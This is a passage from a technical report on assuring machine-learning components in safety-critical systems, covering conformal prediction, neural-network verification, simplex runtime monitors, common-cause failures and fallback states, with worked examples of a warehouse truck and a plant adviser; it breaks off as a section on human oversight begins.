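The calculation uses the largest possible loss for the new case because its outcome is still unknown. With 999 calibration cases, a largest possible loss of 1 and a limit of 1%, the total loss on the calibration cases can be at most 9.

The choice of loss matters as much as the limit. If the loss is the share of people in a scene that the detector misses, a total loss of 9 allows nine scenes in which it misses everyone, or 36 scenes in which it misses one worker out of four. A missed worker would then count for less in a group than alone, which makes no sense when the truck must brake for that worker either way. Case A needs a loss of 1 whenever the detector misses anyone the truck must brake for.

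*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to object detectors. It builds on *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), which describes enlarging the boxes drawn around railway signals. The new method first sets the confidence threshold for keeping a detection, then chooses a margin to add around each box and a list of possible labels for each object. The margin would matter in Case A, because a misplaced box could make a worker appear to be just outside the truck's path.

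The guarantee requires a deterministic detector and independent cases from the same distribution. Successive video frames are not independent, so the team should calibrate on whole encounters. An adviser that samples its answers would not be deterministic unless engineers removed the variation.

### When conditions change

Suppose a new shelving layout raises the share of crouching people from 5% to 15%. If the detector still covers 85% of them and 99.74% of everyone else, overall coverage falls from 99% to 97.5%. A team that knows the new shares can correct for this by weighting each calibration case by its new probability divided by its old one. Each crouching person then counts three times as much as before, and everyone else about 0.9 times as much. The correction fails if the detector's performance on crouching people has also changed, for example because the new shelves cast shadows.

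Angelopoulos and Bates give a bound on the coverage lost when the data distribution changes in an unknown way. The loss is at most twice the weighted average of the total variation distance over the calibration cases. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to the same event. If it is 0.02 for every calibration case, 99% coverage can fall to about 95%. In practice nobody knows the distance exactly, so the bound is more useful for understanding the danger than for certifying a system.

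Giving recent cases more weight keeps the calibration closer to current conditions but effectively leaves less data. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest reducing the weight by 1% for each step back in time. This reduction is too steep for 99% coverage. With 999 calibration cases, those cases together carry slightly less than 99% of the weight and the new case carries the rest, so the prediction set has to include every possible label.

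In a study by Gao and colleagues that included a change in a supplier's production site, coverage rose towards the 90% target as they retrained the model more often, and came closest when they retrained it every five batches. Retraining this often is easier for quality prediction than for a safety function, where each new model needs a new test.

Laboratory data can differ from real use from the start. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (Mukherjee, Di Santi and colleagues, 2025) studies track circuits, which locate trains by sending electrical signals through the rails. The network it describes sorts early signs of trouble into ten types of failure. At 99% confidence, the paper reports sufficient coverage for each type and an average of 1.06 labels per prediction set, so a maintenance worker rarely has more than one diagnosis to consider.

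*Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (2025) applies conformal prediction to the machines that move railway switches. The data contained one recording per failure, almost all made in a laboratory, which Mukherjee and colleagues cut into thousands of overlapping segments. Segments of the same recording resemble one another far more than they resemble the same failure on another railway. The paper therefore shows that the method works within these recordings, but a railway would need field data to claim 99% coverage on its own tracks. Mukherjee and colleagues also propose treating an empty prediction set as a sign of an unknown fault. This can help, but a network may also mistake an unfamiliar fault for a familiar one and give it a high score.

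### Referring uncertain cases to a person

Instead of giving a list of answers, a component can abstain when it is uncertain and refer the case to a person. The more cases it refers, the fewer errors should remain among those it answers. Suppose a plant lets the adviser in Case B act by itself when its confidence is high, and 20,000 recommendations include 100 errors:

| Cases referred | Errors among them | Errors among the rest | Error rate among the rest |
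|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0.50% |
| 1,000 (5%) | 60 | 40 | 0.21% |
| 4,000 (20%) | 90 | 10 | 0.06% |

Researchers often call the share of cases that the component answers itself "coverage", which differs from the coverage of a prediction set. The benefit of referring the other cases to a person depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. If the adviser gives every recommendation a score of 0.995, as in the start-up example, the scores cannot be used to pick out the doubtful ones. The person must also be able to correct the referred errors and have enough time to do so. In Case A there is too little time, so the truck has to brake when the detector is uncertain.

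A plant could also refer every case whose prediction set contains more than one fault. Even with 99% coverage over all cases, more than 1% of the single-fault sets can be wrong. If only 20% of sets contain a single fault and all the errors fall among them, 5% of the answers that the adviser acts on are wrong. The team therefore has to measure the error rate after referral separately.

*Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* (2025) measured undetected errors in an inspection system for steel surfaces. The researchers trained two different networks to distinguish intact steel from four types of defect, giving each network half of the images for its initial training. To estimate uncertainty, they used Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the answers vary. The system flagged an image for a person if the networks disagreed,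 if either was too uncertain, or if the brightness was outside the limits for the predicted class.

The system classified about 96% of the test images correctly, on average over ten training runs. Six wrong classifications, less than 0.1% of the images, triggered no warning. Four of these were images of steel without defects, so two defective parts, or about 0.03%, passed inspection. These figures imply roughly 6,700 test images and 270 wrong classifications, about 98% of which triggered a warning.

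The true rate of undetected errors is probably higher, because the researchers had already used the test images to improve the system. They had found unusual exposure in 34.3% of the flagged images but only 2.4% of the others, and had retrained the networks to cope with it. This is a good use of uncertainty estimates, but the final test should have used new images. Even with new images, two defective parts in 6,700 would be compatible with a rate of up to 0.09% at 95% confidence. The rate per defective part is also higher than the rate per image, and would be twice as high if half the images showed defects.

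The first version of the networks triggered warnings for 1,665 images, about a quarter of the test set. A factory would need to know the number of referrals from the final version to plan its staffing. The study used public datasets and did not test the system on a production line.

### Whether scores belong in a safety calculation

Angelopoulos and Bates agree with Adelard that raw confidence scores may be untrustworthy. They reply that conformal prediction uses the scores to rank cases, not as probabilities, and derives the probability from the ranks of recorded cases with known answers. This reasoning is sound for an average error rate. If the calibration encounters represent real use, a team can use scores to set the detector's braking threshold and include the resulting miss probability in a reliability calculation.

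Adelard's warning still applies to single outputs. An output with a score of 0.995 during start-up may have a 30% risk of error, and a prediction set with 99% average coverage may be equally misleading in that phase. The control room in Case B should therefore display the error rate or coverage measured for the plant's current operating phase. If the team has too few recorded cases from that phase, displaying no figure is safer.

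## Mathematical proofs about neural networks and what they cover

A formal proof about a neural network shows that for every input *x* in a region *R*, including inputs that no one has tested, the network's output has property *P*. The claim holds for rare inputs in *R* as well as common ones, so it needs no operational profile or confidence level. However, engineers have to specify *R* and *P* exactly, which is often impossible for a component trained from examples.

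A verification tool either proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in *R* whose output lacks *P*), or runs out of time without doing either.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a small network in a process plant opens a valve according to the pressure deviation *x*, which ranges from −1 to 1. Its two hidden neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero:

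*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)

*h*₂ = max(0, 2*x* − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The team wants to prove that the valve opening *y* never exceeds 0.6.

The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value of each neuron separately. Both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so the method gives *y* an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1, which is too high to prove anything about 0.6. This happens because the method ignores that *h*₁ reaches 1 only at *x* = 1, where *h*₂ is also 1.

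A linear relaxation keeps part of it by enclosing each ReLU function between straight lines. On this range, *h*₁ is at most (*x* + 1)/2, while *h*₂ is at least 0 and at least 2*x* − 1. Therefore

*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 − max(0, 2*x* − 1)

The right-hand side is largest at *x* = 0.5, where it equals 0.75. This is a tighter bound, but still above 0.6.

Branch-and-bound splits the region and bounds each part separately. If *x* is at most 0, both neurons are zero and so is *y*. If *x* is above 0, *h*₁ equals *x*, so *y* is at most *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1), which never exceeds 0.5. This proves that *y* is below 0.6 in both parts. Interval bounds would still give an upper bound of 1 after the same split.

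Splitting takes a lot of computation, because 30 neurons that can each be on or off give about a billion combinations. The bounds therefore have to be tight enough to settle most parts after a few splits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how much splitting helps in practice. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch-and-bound and proved 1,982 properties in the main track. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses similar relaxations without branching, proved 544.

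### From ACAS Xu to image networks

ACAS Xu, an early test case for such proofs, is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks, giving 186 combinations of property and network to check. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations within a limit of 116 seconds each.

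The table shows how α,β-CROWN performed on ACAS Xu and six other benchmarks.

| Network | Property | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Rules for turn advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | Stable, monotonic or within a range | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power-grid planning | Grid limits hold within a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Cut-down YOLO object detector | Same object found after small pixel changes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
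| VGG16 image classifier | Same class after small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifiers trained to be provable | Same class after small pixel changes | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | Same class after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues described formal methods as limited either by the number of neurons or by the number of inputs that may vary. The VGG16 result suggests that this limit has moved, since the network has 138 million parameters and some of its properties let all 150,528 input values vary. However, a network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties on two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, although the benchmark's designers had removed the easy properties.

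Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but covering larger pixel changes may reduce its accuracy. When developers trained one design in the competition for changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, it classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and tools could prove that 66% would be classified correctly under any such change. When they trained it for changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

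### Wrong proofs and rounding errors

The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the two vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed it had proved all 200 properties. ACT may have a better method, but the organisers counted ten of its results on other benchmarks as incorrect. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark also warn that it may not expose faulty tools, because they removed most cases with known counterexamples. An engineer should not rely on those 200 proofs without an independent check.

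Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counterexamples that violated a property on one type of hardware but not on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one in a million. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid, so more of the proofs they contradicted counted as errors. Incorrect results rose from 5 to 17 for the tool NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA.

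Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that violates the property only within a small tolerance still earns points but doesn't count against another tool's proof, which can leave contradictions unresolved. On a benchmark with 50 properties of an adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, and two other tools reported 17 counterexamples each. Because 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property was reported as both proved and refuted, but no tool lost points.

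Engineers can avoid most such disputes by proving a stricter limit than safety requires. In the valve example, the true maximum of 0.5 is far enough below 0.6 that ordinary rounding would not matter. Engineers also need to verify the exact version of the network that the plant will run, because converting it to a less precise number format changes its parameters.

Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term remedy is to require tools to output proofs that others can check. This would be useful for a tool like Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition and had no incorrect results in the main track, but a separate checker would give engineers a better reason to trust it than its competition record.

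### Robustness is not person detection

Most of the image benchmarks concern robustness. The region *R* is a small box around one recorded image, in which each pixel may change by, for example, 1/255 of the brightness range. *P* requires the output to stay the same. For the detector in Case A, such a proof would cover slight camera noise in that image. If the worker took one step to the side, many pixels would change by much more, and the proof would no longer apply. If the detector had missed the worker in the original image, the proof would show only that it also misses the worker in every other image in *R*.

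Case A requires a proof that covers every image showing a person in the truck's path, but nobody can write down the region that contains those images. Some benchmarks describe changes in the scene instead of changes in pixels, but the regions they cover can still be tiny. In one benchmark of indoor images, the properties cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of about 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but a truck's vibration would move its camera much further.

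Another approach is to attach the network to an image generator. In one benchmark, the generator draws a vehicle from five numbers, one for its distance and four for the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools can then search five dimensions instead of thousands. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 properties, 12 of them by finding counterexamples. A generator for Case A could draw workers in many positions and postures, but a proof would cover only the workers it can draw. The team would still need real recordings to show that the generated images are realistic enough.

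A team could also calculate the share of recorded encounters for which it can prove that the network gives the right output. That share is an estimate from a sample, so it needs as much data as any other statistical claim.

### Tasks that suit proof

Proof works best when a network has few inputs, each with a physical meaning and a known range, and when engineers can state the property to be proved without relying on examples. In a small controller that reads pressure, temperature and flow, for instance, the plant's operating limits define the input region, and the property might be a maximum valve opening. The power-grid benchmark has similar properties, such as limits on voltage and generator output, and α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 despite the networks' more complicated mathematics.

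Monotonic relations are also suitable properties to verify, for example that higher reactor pressure never leads the controller to reduce cooling. A trained network may violate such a relation even when it is physically obvious. On a new benchmark with 50 monotonicity properties of ACAS Xu networks, four tools found counterexamples to all 50.

Some proofs include the equipment that the network controls. One benchmark combines a controller, a model of the equipment and a safety condition in a single network, and tests whether the condition holds throughout the permitted states. The tasks have two to six state variables, and three tools settled all 12 cases, half of them with proofs. The result depends on how well the model matches the equipment. If the main network is too complex for such proofs, engineers can prove the safety of a simple fallback controller instead.

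### Calculating the risk of a whole control loop

When a camera guides a machine, engineers can rarely prove that every reading is right, but they can measure how often readings are wrong and calculate how those errors affect the machine. The calculation needs a model of the perception errors, a model of the machine and its controller, and a definition of the unsafe states.

Suppose a truck in Case A passes through three zones as it approaches a worker. Tests show that the detector misses the worker with a probability of 20% to 30% in the far zone, 5% to 10% in the middle zone and 1% to 2% in the near zone. If misses in different zones are independent, the probability that the truck never brakes is between 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ and 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 6 × 10⁻⁴. A probabilistic model checker does this calculation for thousands of states and transitions, and reports the worst result that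 the measured ranges allow.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use test data to build an interval Markov decision process, a network of states whose transition probabilities are known only within ranges. They divide the machine's possible states into tiles, record the camera system's position estimates in each tile, and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each estimate. They then use the known controller and the equations of motion to find which tiles the machine can reach next. The model checker PRISM calculates the lowest probability of success that the model allows.

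The guarantee has two levels. For example, the team can be 95% confident in the data behind the model, and if the model is right, at least 69% of runs will succeed. Requiring more confidence widens the intervals and lowers the guaranteed success rate.

The model treats the perception error at each step as independent of the previous one. In the truck example, if dark overalls hide the same worker in all three zones, the probability that the truck never brakes could be as high as 2%, over 30 times the calculated worst case.

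The method also has a gap in how it finds the next tiles. It calculates the motion only from the corners of each tile, but a neural controller might choose a different action in the middle. Peper and colleagues report that their models covered all the real runs they compared, which is good evidence but not a proof.

In their first experiment, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. The researchers divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. The model gave a guaranteed success rate of at least 69% from the usual starting point. Every run succeeded in separate tests under unchanged conditions, so the guarantee was very conservative.

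Tile size also has a large effect on the guarantee. In a comparison at the same confidence level, the guaranteed success rate rose from 3.6% with tiles one unit wide to 99.98% with tiles half a unit wide. The main experiment also used half-unit tiles, and Peper and colleagues do not explain why its guarantee was only 69%, though the starting points may have differed. A safety case that used this method would have to justify its choice of tiles.

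### Checking that the model fits the site

The guarantee applies to the conditions in which the team collected the data. Peper and colleagues therefore collect new data where the machine will work and compare it with the model. In each tile, they first treat all possible sets of error probabilities as equally likely, then update this belief with the new counts. They draw many sets of probabilities from the updated belief and calculate the share that lies within the model's intervals. That share is their confidence that the model fits in that tile, and the median over all tiles is the overall score.

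Four datasets from unchanged conditions scored between 0.65 and 0.78, while ten from changed conditions all scored zero. However, the changes were drastic. Even in the mildest of them, the vehicle failed in half of its runs, which an operator would notice without a statistical check. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller changes because they were not certain whether these were outside the model. The experiment therefore does not show whether the check would detect a gradual loss of performance.

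The median can also miss a dangerous mismatch, because almost half of the tiles could fit badly, including all those next to a barrier, without lowering the score. The formal guarantee for new conditions applies to the strictest version of the check, which uses the worst tile. Peper and colleagues avoid that version in practice because tiles with little data make its score too low. A team could instead require a good fit in the tiles from which the machine can reach an unsafe state, and collect more data there.

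The second experiment used one neural network to estimate a car's position from noisy pictures and another to drive the car up a steep hill. The researchers report a guaranteed success rate of 99.91% from two starting states. In both, the car is already close to the top and moving towards it at or near full speed, so it needs only about three or four steps. These two results do not cover the harder part of the task, which is building up enough momentum by rolling back and forth.

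Peper and colleagues name scale as the main limitation. Both experiments had only two state variables. Each tile needs its own test data, and dividing each variable into 20 intervals gives 400 tiles for two variables but 64 million for six.

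## Runtime monitors and fallback controls

A neural network that is too complex to verify formally can still control a machine if a simpler component limits what the network can do. Engineers then verify the simpler component and the point at which it takes over, and assume the network will sometimes be wrong.

### The simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced for control systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. The main controller, here a neural network, performs well but has no safety guarantee. The safety controller is simple enough to analyse and may do no more than halt the machine. A monitor selects which controller operates the machine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*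 (2026) stresses that the safety controller does not have to do the main controller's job. For instance, a brake controller does not need to be able to plan a route.

The switching rule is based on the set of states from which the safety controller can bring the machine back to safety. Engineers work out this set, which control theory calls the controller's region of attraction. The network can issue any command while the machine is inside the region, and the monitor switches to the safety controller when the machine reaches the edge.

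Nesti and colleagues tried this on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor balances upright at the end of a rotating arm. They combined the two angles and two speeds into one number, which is 0 when the rod is in balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated region. The monitor switches to the safety controller at 1 and returns control to the network only below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. It also switches to the safety controller if the network's output is late, a sensible precaution because the slowest of 10,000 cycles took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

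Engineers can't calculate the true region exactly, so they use an estimate that they expect to be smaller. When the researchers varied the pendulum model's parameters by 5%, recovery succeeded from every point they sampled on the estimated edge, though they acknowledge that such sampling is no guarantee.

An estimate that is much too small also causes problems, because the monitor then interrupts the network when nothing is wrong. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) presents a method that reduces these interruptions by constructing the region during operation from the current context and choosing among several safety controllers. In Case A, a single region would have to suit a loaded truck on a wet floor, so an empty truck on a dry floor would brake far too early.

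### Switching in time

A monitor that responds only after the machine has left the safe region may act too late, since one wrong command can put the machine in a state from which it cannot recover. Nesti and colleagues therefore recommend checking the predicted next state. They omitted this check for the pendulum because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was cautious. Reachability analysis calculates every state the machine could reach in the next moments, but it needs much more computation.

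For a truck, the margin is mostly stopping distance. At speed *v*, with braking *a* and a total delay *t*, the truck needs

*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Suppose a truck travels at 2 metres a second and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. There is a delay of 0.1 seconds between checks and another 0.1 seconds before the brakes respond. Including these delays, the truck takes one second and 1.2 metres to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.6 metres in that time, so the monitor has to act when they are 2.8 metres apart. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, this distance grows to 4.9 metres.

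The same calculation can set a speed limit. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) pairs a neural driving system with an obstacle detector that contains no machine learning. The detector uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Geometry guarantees that it detects an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle is at least *kx* + *b* high, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If *k* were 0.05 and *b* were 0.2 metres (invented values), it would always detect a person lying on the floor, 0.3 metres high, from 2 metres away. The truck above could then drive at up to 2.7 metres a second and still stop in time.

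This guarantee assumes that no sensor fails and that obstacles are static. Bansal and colleagues point out that it also holds for obstacles moving away, which covers much motorway driving. People stepping out from between warehouse racks are more like crossing traffic, which Bansal and colleagues leave as an open problem.

### What a monitor can observe

The pendulum's monitor can measure everything it needs, but monitors for most AI components have less information. Adelard classifies these monitors by whether they observe the component's inputs, internal state or outputs.

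An *environment monitor* checks that the component is working inside its ODD. If it is not, the monitor can sound an alarm, slow the machine or hand over to a person. This works for conditions that a separate sensor can measure, such as temperature, but works badly for those that can only be judged from the image, because deciding whether a picture meets a written description of acceptable lighting may be beyond current technology. A light meter in Case A could give a permitted reading while low sun blinds the camera. Adelard suggests narrowing the ODD to conditions that can be measured, or changing the site, for example by installing lamps and checking that they stay on. For a warehouse, a blind on the loading door is probably more useful than software to assess glare.

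A *health monitor* checks for signs of uncertainty inside the component, such as a low confidence score, and can trigger a stop or refer the case to a person. Even with calibration or conformal prediction sets, it depends on the network it is meant to check. If the network misclassifies a crouching worker as a sack with high confidence, the monitor detects no uncertainty and does not respond.

A *behaviour monitor* compares outputs with fixed bounds and can block a command or switch to the fallback. It catches a valve command that is too high or a robot path through a forbidden zone. It does not catch errors that look normal, such as a person detector reporting its usual "nobody ahead" when someone is there. In Case B, a monitor could test each recommendation in a simulation of the plant before the operator sees it, a use that Adelard mentions. It would stop only errors whose consequences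 the simulation reproduces.

Detecting a person the AI has missed therefore requires a monitor that senses the surroundings independently. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards that need AI to perceive the world from guards that do not, such as one that uses conventional navigation to check whether an aircraft has left its permitted airspace. A guard that checks a car's planned moves against the AI's own list of nearby objects cannot protect a pedestrian who is missing from that list. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest changing the task so that a simple guard is enough, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track. In Case A, the equivalent would be aisles that people cannot enter while trucks are moving.

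### Limits that make every output safe

Engineers don't need to judge the AI's outputs if every output that reaches the equipment is safe. Adelard gives the examples of a cap in conventional software and a valve that physically cannot open beyond a certain flow. The AI's errors then cannot cause the hazard in question, however frequent they are.

Combinations of settings have to be safe, as well as each setting on its own. Suppose an AI sets a reactor's feed between 8 and 12 tonnes an hour and its cooling water between 40 and 60 cubic metres an hour, and each tonne of feed needs 4 cubic metres of water. At 12 tonnes the reactor needs 48 cubic metres an hour, so a permitted cooling setting of 40 leaves it 8 short. The team can raise the lower limit for cooling to 48, which wastes water at low feed, or add a conventional rule that cooling in cubic metres must be at least four times the feed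 in tonnes. It may also have to limit how fast the settings change, since a sequence of permitted values can still make a plant oscillate.

This approach suits a handful of numerical settings. It cannot help the detector in Case A, which outputs only "person" or "no person", because a wrong "no person" is always dangerous. Adelard adds that limits alone don't justify using AI, since a random number generator behind the same limits would be just as safe. The team still has to show that the AI does the job better than a conventional controller.

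### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Many errors happen on inputs unlike the training data, so a monitor that recognised such inputs could trigger the fallback before an error caused harm. However, the published evidence for such monitors is weaker than the claims made for them.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called SafeML to a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles following a human driver. A neural network classifies traffic signs from a German benchmark of more than 50,000 images in 43 classes. SafeML compares each image's pixel values, one colour at a time, with those of the training images for the sign the network named. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. SafeML flags the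 image if a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

A Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities, then combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the next vehicle and the quality of its sensors. When everything else is in order, the flag raises the probability of the state "critical ML failure" from 4% to 54%, and the vehicle falls back to a simpler cruise control.

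Going by the labels in the paper's table of ten cases, the network misread six signs. SafeML flagged all six, but it also flagged two of the four signs that the network read correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues mention occasional missed errors but give no detection or false-alarm rate for the whole test set. SafeML may raise many false alarms on ordinary images, because one photograph usually has a narrower range of pixel values than thousands of photographs pooled together.

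*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) reports proper counts for a monitor called FAME, which checks outputs over time against a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things must happen. The test used YOLOv4, an older object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA. The rule required YOLOv4 to detect a pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

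In 100 drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule in 31, and FAME detected 29 of these violations (93.5%). In one of these drives, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor reacted because a pedestrian it had been tracking disappeared. FAME raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives, so its true false-alarm rate in such drives is at most 3.6% per drive at 95% confidence. Yang and Wang do not report whether it raised false alarms in the 69 difficult drives in which the detector followed the rule, where false alarms would be most likely.

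With only 31 failures, the detection rate could be anywhere from 79% to 99%. The scanner in Case A has to catch 99% of the detector's misses, so even the upper end would barely be enough. The two failures that FAME did not detect are also the most worrying kind, because the detector had classified the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue, and the rule did not cover this. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and would add a rule against it, but their rule depends on whether the object is really a pedestrian, and that information is available in the simulator but not on a truck.

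Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors for unfamiliar inputs. It recommends making the AI component itself more robust and examining in the hazard analysis what happens when such an input gets past the monitor. Neither study gives a reason to disagree. FAME needs less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time, so a team can run it to catch flickering detections with little extra computation. However, the team should not count those catches when calculating the accident rate without testing them on its own site.

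### When both safeguards fail together

The accident rate in Case A rises tenfold, to 10⁻⁵ per truck-hour, if the laser scanner fails in 1 of 10 detector misses instead of 1 of 100. The fleet would then have two collisions a year.

Very little dependence is enough to produce this result. Suppose the scanner fails at random in 1% of encounters, and some of the detector's misses have a cause that always makes the scanner fail too.

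| Detector misses with a shared cause | Scanner fails in | Collisions per truck-hour | Fleet collisions per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 100 misses | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 |
| 1% | 1 of 50 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.4 |
| 10% | 1 of 9 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 |
| 50% | 1 of 2 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 |

When 10% of misses have a shared cause, that cause affects only 1 encounter in 100,000. It raises the scanner's overall failure rate from 1% to 1.001%, an increase that no test of the scanner alone would reveal.

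Glare, dirt and dark clothing can each cause the camera and the laser scanner to fail together. Dust from one aisle settles on both sensors, for example, and both can miss a person in dark overalls. Both safeguards also fail if they use the same brakes and the brakes fail. In a second experiment by Nesti and colleagues, with a small wheeled robot, the software strictly separates the neural controller from the safety functions, but both use distances from the same lidar.

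Software can also make safeguards with separate sensors depend on each other. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software that merged radar, lidar and camera data kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never determined where she was going.

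Bansal and colleagues prove that a safety layer must not use the output of any function that the supervised AI function depends on, because a fault in that output could cause errors in both. They allow a layer that supervises obstacle detection to use the AI's lane detection, which obstacle detection does not depend on, so that the car does not have to brake for obstacles in other lanes.

However, they define independence narrowly, to mean that neither function uses the other's output. Both functions use the same camera and lidar data, so one patch of glare could impair both. They call the risk "marginally higher" when both fail, but the increase depends on how often wrong lane data misleads the safety layer. Suppose wrong lane data misleads the safety layer half the time, a missed obstacle always leads to unsafe driving when the layer is misled, and wrong lane data directly causes unsafe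 driving in 10% of cases. The probability of unsafe driving when both functions fail is then 55%, compared with 10% if the safety layer ignores lane data. A scanner that ignored people outside the aisle boundaries marked by the AI would have the same weakness.

Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible to confirm complete independence, but that a team can gain modest confidence in it and notice signs that it is absent. The team can first list everything the two safeguards share, from the power supply to the brakes, and then expose both at once to each suspected cause, such as dust on both windows, low sun at the loading door, or fog from the cold store. If dust accounts for 10% of the detector's misses, 59 staged encounters with dusty windows and no scanner failure would show with 95% confidence that dust contributes at most half a percentage point. That is half of the 1% the calculation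 allows, so a second cause of the same size would use up the rest.

Minor faults give earlier warning of a shared cause than complete failures do because they are more common. Suppose the camera and the scanner each react late in 1% of encounters. If these delays are independent, both will be late in about 3 of the fleet's 30,000 encounters over eight weeks. A count of 30 would be clear evidence of a shared cause, although the team could not determine from it how often both fail completely.

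### Choosing a safe state

A truck is usually safe when it stands still, though less so on a ramp with its load raised. Stopping everything often doesn't make a running process safe. If a chemical reaction gives off heat, a full stop also shuts off the cooling and the stirrer, and the reactor may overheat. The safe response is to stop the feed but keep cooling and stirring. If the reactor is already being emptied, finishing may be safer than stopping.

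In *Physical AI Safety*, an article for automation engineers, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) makes this point about robots that lose permission to act mid-movement. Plants may already have suitable exits, such as the position a valve takes when it loses power, or the machine states in the PackML standard for packaging machines and the ISA-88 standard for batch processes. Engineers still have to check that these exits cover everything the AI can start. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing permission at random moments in tests, comparing what happens with the approved plan, and recording how long the withdrawal takes to reach the actuator. The switching margin should include that time. If the exit is a handover to an operator, the team also needs evidence that the operator can take over in time.

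The fallback must also be tolerable when the monitor is wrong. Suppose a monitor on the trucks catches 95% of the detector's misses and raises a false alarm in 1% of encounters. With 200,000 encounters and 20 misses a year, it would trigger 19 necessary stops and about 2,000 needless ones. Because only about one stop in a hundred would be necessary, drivers would soon stop trusting the monitor.

Nuclear plants reduce this problem by layering their control systems. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that keeps the running plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system verified to the highest standard. The limitation system does not need the same level of proof, because its purpose is to make shutdowns rare, since they are expensive and can be complicated. On a truck, a middle layer could slow the vehicle whenever the camera and scanner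 disagree, leaving the scanner to trigger a full stop.

Bansal and colleagues soften interventions in another way, by giving the AI a second attempt when it proposes an unsafe action. The safety layer reports which limit the action would break, and imposes its own action only if the second proposal fails the same check. The car may then steer around an obstacle instead of stopping in front of it, but the second attempt takes time. If it took 0.3 seconds, the truck travelling at 2 metres a second would need another 0.6 metres of margin, plus half a metre to allow for a person walking towards it.

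## What human oversight can contribute to safety

When a fallback hands control to an operator, the operator becomes one of the system's safeguards. Engineers then need to specify the operator's job as precisely as a scanner's, including how quickly the operator must respond and how often the response may fail.

### The overseer's task

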